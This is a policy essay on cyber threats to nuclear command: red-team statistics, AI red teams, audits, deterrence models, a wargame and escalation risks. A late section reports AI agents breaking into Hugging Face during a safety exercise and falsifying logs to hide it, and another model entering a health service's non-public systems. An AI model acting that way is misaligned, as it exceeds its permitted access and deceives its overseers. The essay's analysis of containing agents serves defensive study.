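System owners often restrict what their red teams can do. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin recalls watching an Army exercise in which the opposing force was supposed to be free to invent its own tactics. Its red team told him that it was highly constrained in what it could do in cyberspace. The limits may have been sensible, since shutting down the network early would disrupt everyone else's training. But an exercise run under such limits is not evidence that the network is secure. Lin also wants red-team reports to go to the people who oversee a programme, because its managers have an incentive to neglect security problems.

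Testing attacks on a live nuclear command network is dangerous because a successful attack could block a genuine order. Red teams can carry out destructive attacks on a replica, but they still need access to the live system to compare its software, settings and connections with the replica's. Any difference could conceal a vulnerability in the live system. Red teams can also test one live channel at a time while the others remain in service.

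### Working with parts missing

Some attacks will succeed, so staff also have to practise without the equipment they normally use. Five communication channels can fail in 30 combinations that leave at least one working, few enough to rehearse them all over several years. Crews shouldn't know in advance which channels will fail. In some exercises a channel should stay up and deliver false information, which is harder to cope with than losing the channel.

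No exercise can fully reproduce a nuclear war. Lin points out that nobody has tested the American system from end to end in a real nuclear environment, and he expects unforeseen problems of unknown size. In its section on test resources, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), says it wants test ranges that can assess many systems together under conditions that include nuclear effects.

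The sequence has to start again after a change such as a software update, a new supplier or a new connection. A small change may need only a revised map and tests of the component and its links, but a change to equipment that several channels share requires another test attack on the whole system.

### What a clean result proves

If a system withstands n independent attacks, the highest breach rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

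highest compatible breach rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Attacks without a breach | The breach rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true breach rate were above 9.5%, a red team would have less than a 5% chance of completing 30 trials in a row without a breach. A team that needs a month for each attack would take 25 years to complete 300 attacks, and by then the owner would have replaced much of the system.

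One breach in 30 trials raises the upper limit to about 15%. If the flaw is then repaired, the repaired version has not yet been attacked, so the other 29 trials can't be counted as clean trials of it.

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the calculation treats the trials as independent samples of what a real attacker would do. A team that tries the same few methods 30 times learns little more than it would from trying each once.

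A real attacker also picks the weakest route. Suppose a system has ten routes in, nine of them perfectly secure, and attacks on the tenth succeed 63% of the time. A red team that tried each route three times would still fail on all 30 attempts one time in 20. An attacker who chose a route at random would get in about 6% of the time, but one who had studied the system and knew the weak route would get in 63% of the time.

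The breach rate also applies only to attackers as good as the testers. If attackers improve the following year, the old trials can't show how much the rate has risen. A breach is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than a clean result is of security, and a red team is most useful for the flaws it finds.

### AI red teams and when to retest

Skilled human testers are scarce, so most owners test only a few important systems, and only occasionally. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need to attack their own systems with AI agents, which can continuously probe thousands of targets, including obscure ones that people never had time to test. Their economic argument assumes a profit-seeking criminal without a state's resources, so it doesn't apply to nuclear command, but agents would still let defenders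 test more components there. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. At that price, 30 runs against each of 250 components would cost about $1.3 million, though building accurate replicas of those components would probably cost far more.

Thirty runs of one model are not equivalent to 30 independent attackers. Even 300 runs without a break-in show only that this model, with these tools, rarely breaks into this replica. The owner should test with models from several developers, and use people for physical steps such as swapping a part or persuading a guard to open a door.

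Zhuo and colleagues found that the standard benchmarks for attack agents don't cover some critical steps of an attack, such as combining several exploits or controlling code already inside a network. They recommend confining the agents to audited cyber ranges. A range for testing nuclear command systems should have no outside connection, because agents under test reached real organisations' systems in 2026.

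A clean test result is valid only until a stronger model appears. An owner who had tested a network like Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no successful attacks until GPT-6 Astra came out.

At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. An annual test is therefore too infrequent on its own. A reasonable schedule would be:

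- an AI red team every three months, and within weeks of the release of a clearly stronger model
- a full attack led by people every year
- extra tests after any significant change to the system

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An owner who tests with the best closed model as soon as it comes out has about that long to repair or isolate the flaws it finds before anyone can download a model of similar skill. The owner may not have this head start against a rival that builds leading models itself.

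### What American auditors have found

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, called for an assessment of how well US nuclear systems would withstand an advanced cyberattack. Matteucci notes that in 2017 a task force of the board recommended that the military defend a cyber "thin line" of its most vital weapons.

GAO's 2018 audit of weapons under development reported that testers had taken control of systems with simple tools. Tests "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities", according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). The news site HSToday reported that GAO studied test reports and interviewed officials from nine programme offices, which it did not treat as a representative sample. The audit therefore can't show what share of American weapons had such flaws.

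GAO's findings probably understate how many flaws those weapons had. Lin lists GAO's reasons: the military had not tested every weapon, its tests did not cover everything a sophisticated adversary might do, and testers skipped some tests that would have interfered with operations. The officials responsible for the weapons were still confident in their security and discounted GAO's findings.

Congress had by then ordered a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand cyberattack. The first assessment is classified, but Breaking Defense reported that it worried Congress enough to make it demand a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the recommendations. The Pentagon also had to write a concept of operations for defending the system against cyberattack, which suggests that the Pentagon lacked an adequate one.

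More recent public findings are mostly about the testers' capacity. In January 2025 DOT&E reported that the testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI, cyberattack and other new threats, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025).

In its latest annual report, *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E said it had too little data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would keep working under cyberattack. It also repeated recommendations it had made in each of the previous two years. These are not nuclear systems, but the findings are a poor sign because the command that runs them specialises in cyberwarfare.

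GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts at DOT&E since May 2025 limit the "depth and breadth" of its oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon is also trying to field weapons faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published two days later, found that some programmes had entered a fast-track process with technology that was not ready. Fewer testers and faster schedules make flaws more likely to reach service, though neither finding shows that this has happened in nuclear command.

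Outsiders depend on these reports, and the watchdog group POGO objected when DOT&E removed links to 25 years of them. In August 2026, however, DOT&E's website listed reports going back to 2000.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review independently examines a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways they could lead to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use. It can cover policy and procedures that a red team would not test.

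The American model for such reviews dates from 1992, when the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired a committee that heard outside experts, used red teaming and considered dissenting views. Its review led to more than 50 steps, according to Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024). Much of the committee's report is still secret. The best-documented result is the addition of coded control devices to missile submarines, which the Navy finished in 1996 or 1997, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such reviews. Four or five years was a tolerable time to wait for these devices, but it would be a very long time to leave a software flaw that AI can find.

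In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review, "similar to" the one in 1992, of the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. The Pentagon has apparently published none of their findings. Its November 2024 *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* asserted that the country has "rigorous procedural and technical safeguards" against mistaken launch, but it gave no test results and did not mention the review.

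Even a favourable verdict from 2024 would now be out of date, because no model had then completed AISI's simulated company attacks. In September 2026, NTI's Isabelle Williams called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that testers can adequately validate the technology. If testers can't adequately validate a component, more testing won't settle whether it is safe, so its owner has to limit what it can do.

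A state can carry out a review without a treaty or a rival's consent, but the results help only if someone acts on them. For this reason, NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* urged Congress to oversee the American review.

### Signs of a failing programme

An evaluator who can't see every test result can still learn a lot from how the owner runs its tests. These are bad signs:

- Nobody can produce a current map of one launch order's path, or two offices produce different maps.
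- Every component has a certificate, but nobody has tested the links between them.
- The same finding returns year after year, or managers close it without a retest.
- Testers work on a replica and can't compare it with the live configuration.
- The programme's manager chooses the red team's targets and decides who reads its report.
- The red team never gets in, and nobody has planted a flaw to check whether it would find one.
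- Crews know before an exercise which equipment will fail.
- The last AI red team used a model that has since been overtaken by one that rivals can download.

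## What cyberattack and hardening do to deterrence

A rival considering a first strike acts on its own estimate of whether retaliation would follow, and it can't see the target's test results. Hardening therefore deters the rival only if it changes that estimate.

### The attacker's choice

Suppose a government would gain G from a first strike that brings no retaliation, and would lose L if retaliation comes. Peace counts as zero. If r is the chance of retaliation, striking beats peace only when (1 − r) × G is larger than r × L, which means:

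r < G ÷ (G + L)

If retaliation would hurt 99 times as much as a clean strike would help (G = 1, L = 99), the threshold is 1%, so the government should strike only if it is more than 99% sure of escaping retaliation.

Reliably preventing retaliation is very hard. If the victim has three independent forces and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all three is only 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of retaliation. To reduce that to 1%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7% against each force.

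A plan that also depends on a cyber tool is riskier still. If the attacker is 90% sure that the tool will work, and failure means certain retaliation, the chance of retaliation rises to 23%. Better missiles can't bring that below the threshold, because the 10% chance that the tool fails is already ten times the threshold.

The comparison changes once leaders stop expecting peace. If they expect to lose W by waiting, the condition becomes:

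r < (G + W) ÷ (G + L)

If leaders think a war is coming anyway, so that W = 50, the threshold rises to 51%. The plan with a 23% chance of retaliation, which was reckless in peacetime, now looks like the lesser evil, even though weapons and protections are unchanged. The threshold reaches 23% even if leaders see only a 44% chance of a war in which they would lose 50.

Hardening that deters an attacker in a calm period can therefore fail to deter it in a crisis. To deter this attacker when it is sure that war is coming, hardening would have to reduce its confidence in the cyber tool from 90% to below about 57%.

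Among other simplifications, the calculation treats all retaliation as equally bad, but strategists disagree about whether it is. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics see little value in destroying 90% of a large arsenal, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long followed the opposite view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the calculation, cutting the expected loss from 99 to 19 raises the threshold from 1% to 5%.

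It also leaves out moral and political restraint. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but never used that advantage to attack. In addition, r is only a belief and may be badly wrong.

### A weapon that has to stay secret

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a state can show its nuclear missiles to a rival and lose little, because the rival can't stop them. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square. By contrast, they argue, a state that reveals a cyber weapon shows the victim what to repair. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

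Cyber weapons are poorly suited to making threats, because a vague warning sounds like a bluff and a detailed one lets the target block the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It makes a state more likely to use a cyber weapon than to threaten with it.

When one side has secretly broken into the other's nuclear command system, each expects the other to back down in a crisis. The attacker sees no need to give way because it believes it can keep the victim's forces from launching. The victim, unaware of the intrusion, still trusts its deterrent and takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

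Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a victim that never discovers an intrusion than about one that discovers it and rushes to launch before losing its weapons. Many writers worry most about the second case. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possible outcomes of a crisis roughly as follows.

| What the victim finds | If its command system is intact | If an intruder has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
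| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war, because the victim overrates its position |
| An intrusion it can't remove | The rival can bluff, or the victim may launch in haste | The rival can coerce the victim, or the victim may launch in haste |
| An intrusion it removes | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They expect the greatest danger between unequal powers, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side has a good chance of breaking into the weaker side's nuclear command system, and the weaker side may not notice. An ally that relies on the victim's nuclear protection may also take risks without knowing the protection has failed.

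The argument depends on the attacker trusting its own tool. A government that is only 60% sure the tool will work has much less reason to stand firm. The contrast with nuclear weapons is also less sharp for command systems than for missiles. States have always kept their command codes, links and procedures secret, so rivals were guessing about them long before anyone could hack them.

Still, better detection without quick repair moves a victim from the first row of the table to the second, where it knows that it may be about to lose its weapons. Slow certification of repairs is therefore a problem for crisis stability as well as for security.

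### Why deterrence may survive AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence because states have duplicate channels and forces, victims would take countermeasures, and nobody can rehearse the attack.

AI could help an attacker search for submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other.

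The countermeasures can be cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. It doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's. In peacetime it only has to leave the attacker with a few per cent of doubt.

Rehearsal is the hardest of these problems for a cyberattacker, and AI solves only part of it. AI can make practice runs on a replica easier, but they measure only how well the attack works on the replica. If the attack succeeds there 99% of the time and the attacker is 80% sure that the replica matches the real system in every way that matters, the attacker can be only about 79% sure of success against the real system.

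Only better intelligence can raise that figure above 80%, however many more rehearsals the attacker runs, and intelligence goes out of date whenever the owner changes a setting or replaces a part. The attacker also needs the cyber tool, the submarine hunt and the missile strikes to work within the same few minutes, and nobody has ever carried out such an operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would really trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

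All this is a convincing reason not to strike in peacetime, but a weaker one in a crisis. With a tool that is 79% reliable and the same three forces to destroy, the chance of retaliation is 32%, below the 51% that leaders might accept if they thought war was coming.

Winter-Levy also accepts that a victim may adapt too slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realise, because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. AI could create similar periods of vulnerability if it improves faster than the victim can respond. The victim might not notice a sudden improvement in how the attacker analyses data it already collects, though it would notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean.

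### What a large AI lead could change

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) develops the argument of his earlier blog post. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because the equipment costs too much, and that a country well ahead in AI could make the equipment cheap by automating most of the engineering. He expects this to become possible by the mid-2030s.

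The attack would combine several advantages:

- Missiles fired from submarines on low, flat paths would leave the victim very little time to respond.
- Cyberattacks would confuse or delay the victim's launch on warning, keeping its missiles in their silos. (Pimpale doubts that anyone could disable launch on warning outright by hacking.)
- Radar satellites would find mobile launchers and the surface wakes of submarines, which underwater drones would then follow.
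- Very accurate warheads with small yields would destroy the silos. He estimates tens of thousands of deaths instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to attack.
- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived.

Pimpale's evidence supports only part of the tenfold drop in costs he predicts. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show how much of their spending AI could automate. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of that spending. If AI made all of it free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the drop would have to come from production.

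Some of the hardware might become much cheaper. Star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. But his example of a successful missile defence needs an even larger drop. The price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

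Missile defence is also far from able to stop a large attack. According to pimpale's blog post, the United States has 44 interceptors that each hit 55% of the time. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only 63%. A single submarine can carry far more than 11 warheads.

If AI did make defence that good, though, an attacker would have less reason to fear retaliation. If a future system had a 90% chance of stopping everything that survived a successful strike, the chance of retaliation would fall from 14% to 1.4%, close to the peacetime threshold. This is the most worrying part of the argument, and hardening the victim's command system does little to counter such a defence.

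This result doesn't hold if the attack plan depends on a cyber tool. If the tool has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of retaliation stays above 11%, because a victim whose command system still works would launch far more missiles than the defence could stop. A careful attacker would therefore build a plan that works without cyber delay and treat any delay as a bonus, which hardening takes away.

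Timing also works against the attacker. Pimpale argues in a blog post that a surprise strike is easiest in peacetime, because mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But in peacetime a government has the least reason to accept any risk. It might accept much more in a crisis, but by then the victim has probably dispersed its forces.

He estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into this capability, but he put the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival that saw the satellites go up would have time to respond, unless the lead kept growing or the attacker disguised what it was building. He considers both possible, since better AI can speed up AI research and a weapons constellation could pass for a data centre in space.

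Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next several years. Nobody has built the sensors and interceptors that Pimpale's attacker needs, and AI doesn't remove the problem of rehearsal. Their case would be much weaker if one country combined a lasting AI lead with effective missile defence.

### A wargame with 580 players

These arguments depend on how leaders would behave, and there are no real cases to study. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied the question using a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

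The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit against the rival's nuclear command system, a vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. The exploit had a "high probability of success" and would stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability learned, in nearly the same words, that the rival had such an exploit against them.

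Every team first planned a response to an uprising that the neighbour had stirred up in a border region, and none used nuclear weapons. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The results were as follows.

| Team had | Used or planned nuclear weapons | Used the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% | 92% |
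| Vulnerability only | 0% | None supplied |
| Neither | 0% | None supplied |

Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The vulnerability did not make teams strike first out of fear. Having an exploit made teams less restrained, and almost 90% of the teams that had one put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario.

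It also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Nineteen of them combined a cyberattack on nuclear command with other strikes, and only four planned such strikes without one.

Some teams held back at first because they were vulnerable themselves. In the milder scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a vulnerability. That difference had disappeared by the second scenario. A mutual threat to command systems may therefore restrain states in a small crisis but not in a large one.

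Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the main result doesn't fully support that interpretation, because teams that trusted the exploit were believing what the researchers had told them. Better evidence of overconfidence is that, in the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams that received no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

The numbers are small. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit and three with both used nuclear weapons. Nine teams against none is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 21% and 11% easily could be. Only about 15% of the players had cyber expertise, and 16% had nuclear expertise. No opponent responded to their moves, and they faced no real consequences. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to test whether even an extreme one would matter.

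The game also didn't test the case that Gartzke and Lindsay fear most, in which a victim stays confident because it has found no intruder. Every vulnerable team knew that it was vulnerable. The teams' restraint fits the idea that a victim who learns about a weakness may become more willing to compromise.

### Evidence that states plan such attacks

In April 2016 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States was developing ways to defeat missiles "left of launch", or before they leave the ground. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) describes cyberattacks on missiles and command systems as part of this effort. Officials argued that the country could never afford enough interceptors to shoot down every missile.

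The part of McKeon's testimony that Futter quotes doesn't mention cyberattack. Futter also thought the plans were almost certainly meant for small arsenals, and that the United States was very unlikely to attempt a disarming strike on Russia or China. But he doubted that the United States could convince either country of this. They can count interceptors but can't see cyber weapons, and using one probably requires breaking into the target's networks long before a war.

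Gartzke and Lindsay describe an older example, an American Cold War programme called CANOPY WING. It is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents listed ways to block Soviet communications just before an attack, destroy command centres, and send false orders to aircraft and submarines in simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay admit the details are sketchy but think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyberattacks to such plans.

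Even Lindsay, who stresses how hard such attacks are, thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attempt them. This evidence shows that governments have considered such attacks worth planning for, so their rivals have reason to worry. It doesn't prove that any state has working access to a rival's nuclear command today.

### What fear does on its own

A state that fears for its deterrent will react whether or not the threat is real. Pimpale expects such states to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also threaten the satellites that track their forces, or sabotage the rival's AI and chip industries. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of papers in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that hype about new technology can shape which weapons states test and field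 long before a crisis.

Building more weapons makes some sense as a response to better tracking. If a rival can destroy 90% of 100 mobile launchers, ten survive. If AI raises that share to 98%, the owner needs 500 launchers to keep ten. Such an arms race is expensive, but it restores the deterrent.

Extra launchers are a poor defense against cyberattack, because crews who receive no order will not launch, however many there are. A state that fears for its command system is more likely to change who can order a launch and when. In the wargame, several vulnerable teams chose to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to launch if the rival made a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The team planned to announce this order to the rival.

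Under a 2022 law, North Korea similarly threatens to use nuclear weapons if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming, according to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026).

Futter warned in 2016 that American cyber plans would give Russia more reason to keep its forces on high alert, and might lead China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. According to pimpale, China is moving towards launch on warning, but this may have other causes, such as more accurate American missiles.

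Launch on warning and delegated authority make retaliation more likely, which should deter a first strike. They also make waiting more dangerous for the rival. If the rival sees a 10% chance that the nervous state will launch by mistake during a crisis, its expected loss from waiting is 9.9, and striking first becomes the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation is below about 11%, up from 1%. The rival may still hold back, because the chance of retaliation has risen too, but deterrence cannot prevent an unintended launch.

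Some of the responses cause accidents more directly. Winter-Levy gives the example of driving mobile launchers faster to make them harder to hit. A state might also send fewer messages to its forces so that a rival can't intercept them, which leaves crews less informed.

### Which hardening reduces the pressure

Hardening makes a crisis safer when it lets leaders wait. It should make retaliation more certain without making it faster or protecting the state from the other side's retaliation.

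Schneider's 2026 paper connects this to the shape of the network. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but it tempts an attacker, who may think one successful intrusion would disable the whole system. Many small nodes with several paths between them give the attacker less confidence, but they cost more and are harder to manage.

She argues that states can either build duplicate nodes or defend the few they have. Defending them is cheaper, but a state can't prove that the defences will hold. Her argument also applies to modern warning systems. They collect data from many sensors, so losing one does little harm, but they increasingly process that data in a few large centres.

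Schneider considers attacks that make operators distrust their data more likely, and therefore more dangerous, than attacks that shut down a whole network. A complicated network that combines data by algorithm is especially exposed because staff can't easily tell which part to distrust. The extra paths should therefore be simple enough for people to check by hand.

| Measure | What it does to a rival's plan | What it does to decisions in a crisis | Overall pressure |
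|---|---|---|---|
| Separate command posts and channels | No single intrusion is enough | Leaders can afford to wait | Lower |
| Submarine links that last for days | Delay achieves little | Leaders can confirm an attack first | Lower |
| Stronger protection for one central hub | Harder to carry out, still tempting | Leaders can wait while they trust the hub | Lower, unless trust fails |
| Better detection without fast repair | Raises the risk of discovery | Leaders may learn of a danger they can't remove | Uncertain |
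| Launch on warning | Harder to destroy missiles in silos | Minutes to decide, on data that may be false | Higher |
| Authority delegated in advance | Killing the leaders achieves less | More people can make a fatal mistake | Higher, least so for submarines |
| Automatic retaliation | The same | No person can correct a false signal | Much higher |
| Cyber tools for use before launch | None, since they protect no link | The rival fears losing its own weapons | Higher |

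Missile defence adds pressure, even though it looks defensive. It reduces the harm its owner would suffer from retaliation, so a rival may see it as preparation for a first strike. A better radio receiver on a submarine is much less threatening because it does not shield cities from retaliation.

Hardening deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, but publishing details of the protections would help an intruder get around them. Gartzke and Lindsay describe a version of this problem for attackers. Schneider and colleagues recommend investing in resilient networks partly because an uncertain attacker may decide the attack isn't worth trying.

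The owner can create that uncertainty without revealing its code. It can announce that orders travel by several separate routes, let a rival see submarines go to sea, and disclose, as Britain does, that fallback orders exist. A rival that knows this has to lower its estimate of an attack's chance of success, but learns almost nothing that would help it break in.

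## Keeping espionage and accidents from looking like a first strike

A state that monitors its command networks well will sometimes find an intruder in them. In a crisis, leaders may have to respond before anyone knows what the intruder wants.

### Spying or preparing to attack

If staff found foreign code on a machine that relays launch orders, leaders would want to know whether it was a malfunction, an accident or an attack. They would also want to know who launched it, who authorised it, which systems it had reached and whether worse was to come. These questions come from *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a four-year study by American and Chinese experts. Even long investigations rarely answer all of them with certainty.

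The code alone may not show whether an intruder means to spy or to sabotage, because both can begin with the same intrusion. As a veteran cyber operator quoted in the study put it, "when you are in, you are in". A rival may even be spying defensively, for example to check that nobody is about to attack it.

Leaders therefore have to rely heavily on context. Suppose code that could block messages turns up in 90% of intrusions that prepare for an attack and in 30% of those meant only for spying. In quiet times, perhaps one intrusion in 1,000 prepares for an attack, and finding such code raises the chance to only 0.3%. In a crisis, leaders might assume that one in ten does, and the same code would then raise the chance to 25%.

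Every response to an intrusion has a drawback. If the victim leaves the intruder in place to watch it, the victim may lose the link when it most needs it. If the victim removes the intruder, a rival that was spying for reassurance can no longer see the victim's forces. If the victim also raises its alert level as a precaution, the rival sees what look like preparations for war and no longer has the access it might have used to learn the reason for them.

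The two countries in the study are also likely to misread each other in different ways. Chinese experts assumed American officials knew that China's smaller arsenal could not disarm the United States, so China may underestimate how threatening its spying would look. That assumption is less safe now that the arsenal is growing rapidly, as American officials noted in 2021. China sees itself as weaker in cyberspace and could take any intrusion as an American attempt to disable its missiles before launch.

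### When one satellite serves two kinds of war

Dual-use command systems give a rival a reason to attack nuclear command even if it does not want a nuclear war. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, points out that the American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also alert the defences against conventional ones. If those defences were stopping Chinese missiles in a war in Asia, China might attack the satellites to get its missiles through. The attack would also leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear launch.

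Under the plans Acton described in 2018, the United States would eventually rely on only six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with limited backup on the ground and in aircraft. An American general acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous monitoring of all potential launch sites.

Acton calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) describes two ways it could lead to nuclear war, apart from the familiar fear of losing weapons before using them. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim thinks a conventional attack on its satellites is preparation for a nuclear one. In the "damage-limitation window", the victim understands the attack correctly but fears that it will soon be unable to find or intercept the enemy's nuclear weapons, so it feels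 pressure to act while it still can.

Levite and colleagues write that China may use one command system for both its conventional and its nuclear missiles. If so, an American cyberattack meant to stop the conventional missiles could also cut off the nuclear ones. The Pentagon also has a project to link sensors and communications across all its services, which officials have said will be "intertwined" with nuclear command.

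New weapons can entangle systems that used to be separate. Satellites are probably the best way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which most missile-warning radars would miss. Acton expects that if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia and perhaps China would use their warning satellites in a conventional war, giving the United States a reason to attack those satellites.

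No war between major nuclear powers has tested this argument, so it relies on what the equipment does and what military doctrines call for. The incentives are clear enough, but we can only guess how leaders would interpret a damaged satellite.

### What autonomous agents change

AI agents have already entered systems their developers did not want them to enter. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A month earlier, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Neither target was related to nuclear weapons, but an agent could also stray into the network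 of a contractor that maintains a warning radar.

An AI agent's operators might be unable to explain an intrusion in time. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A week is far too long if leaders must decide within a missile's half-hour flight.

Intrusions were already hard to attribute before AI agents. Levite and colleagues describe Russian hackers who took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them in at least 35 countries, and malware at the 2018 Winter Olympics that carried forged signs of North Korean work. When the intruder is an agent, the victim has to find out which country it came from and whether a government ordered the intrusion, a company lost control of its agent, or a thief was running a stolen model.

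Two automated systems could also escalate a minor incident by responding to each other. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a warning that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack. If each automated response took 10 seconds and a human review took 20 minutes, the systems could exchange 120 responses before anyone had finished reviewing the first.

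Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack those systems autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. These rules cover attacks that someone might authorise, but an agent could also stray into those systems without authorisation. An operator can reduce that risk by giving each agent a fixed list of permitted machines and a time limit, both enforced by separate software. Logs that the agent can't alter would help the operator show a foreign government what happened.

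### Five remedies

The table tests five remedies against three events that leaders could mistake for the start of a first strike.

| Remedy | A spy in a nuclear network | A conventional attack on a dual-use satellite | An agent that strays into a nuclear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to interfere | Less spying, but each discovery looks worse | Helps only if it covers satellites and holds in wartime | Gives the agent's owner a reason to report it |
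| Separate networks | Little effect | Removes the conventional motive | Fewer connections to follow |
| Approval rules | Leaders weigh the risk beforehand | Leaders weigh the risk beforehand | Helps only if the rules limit where agents can go |
| Hotline | Allows an explanation, which may be a lie | Allows a warning or a statement of limited aims | Very useful if the owner knows what happened |
| Threat of nuclear retaliation | Hard to believe | Somewhat easier to believe | Cannot deter an accident |

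### A pledge that nobody can inspect

Levite and colleagues describe several forms a pledge could take. The two countries could agree on a general description of what is off limits, or each could give the other a list. They could also agree that a victim will report an intrusion into its core nuclear systems and that the intruder will then withdraw or explain itself. Any of these pledges could be limited to peacetime.

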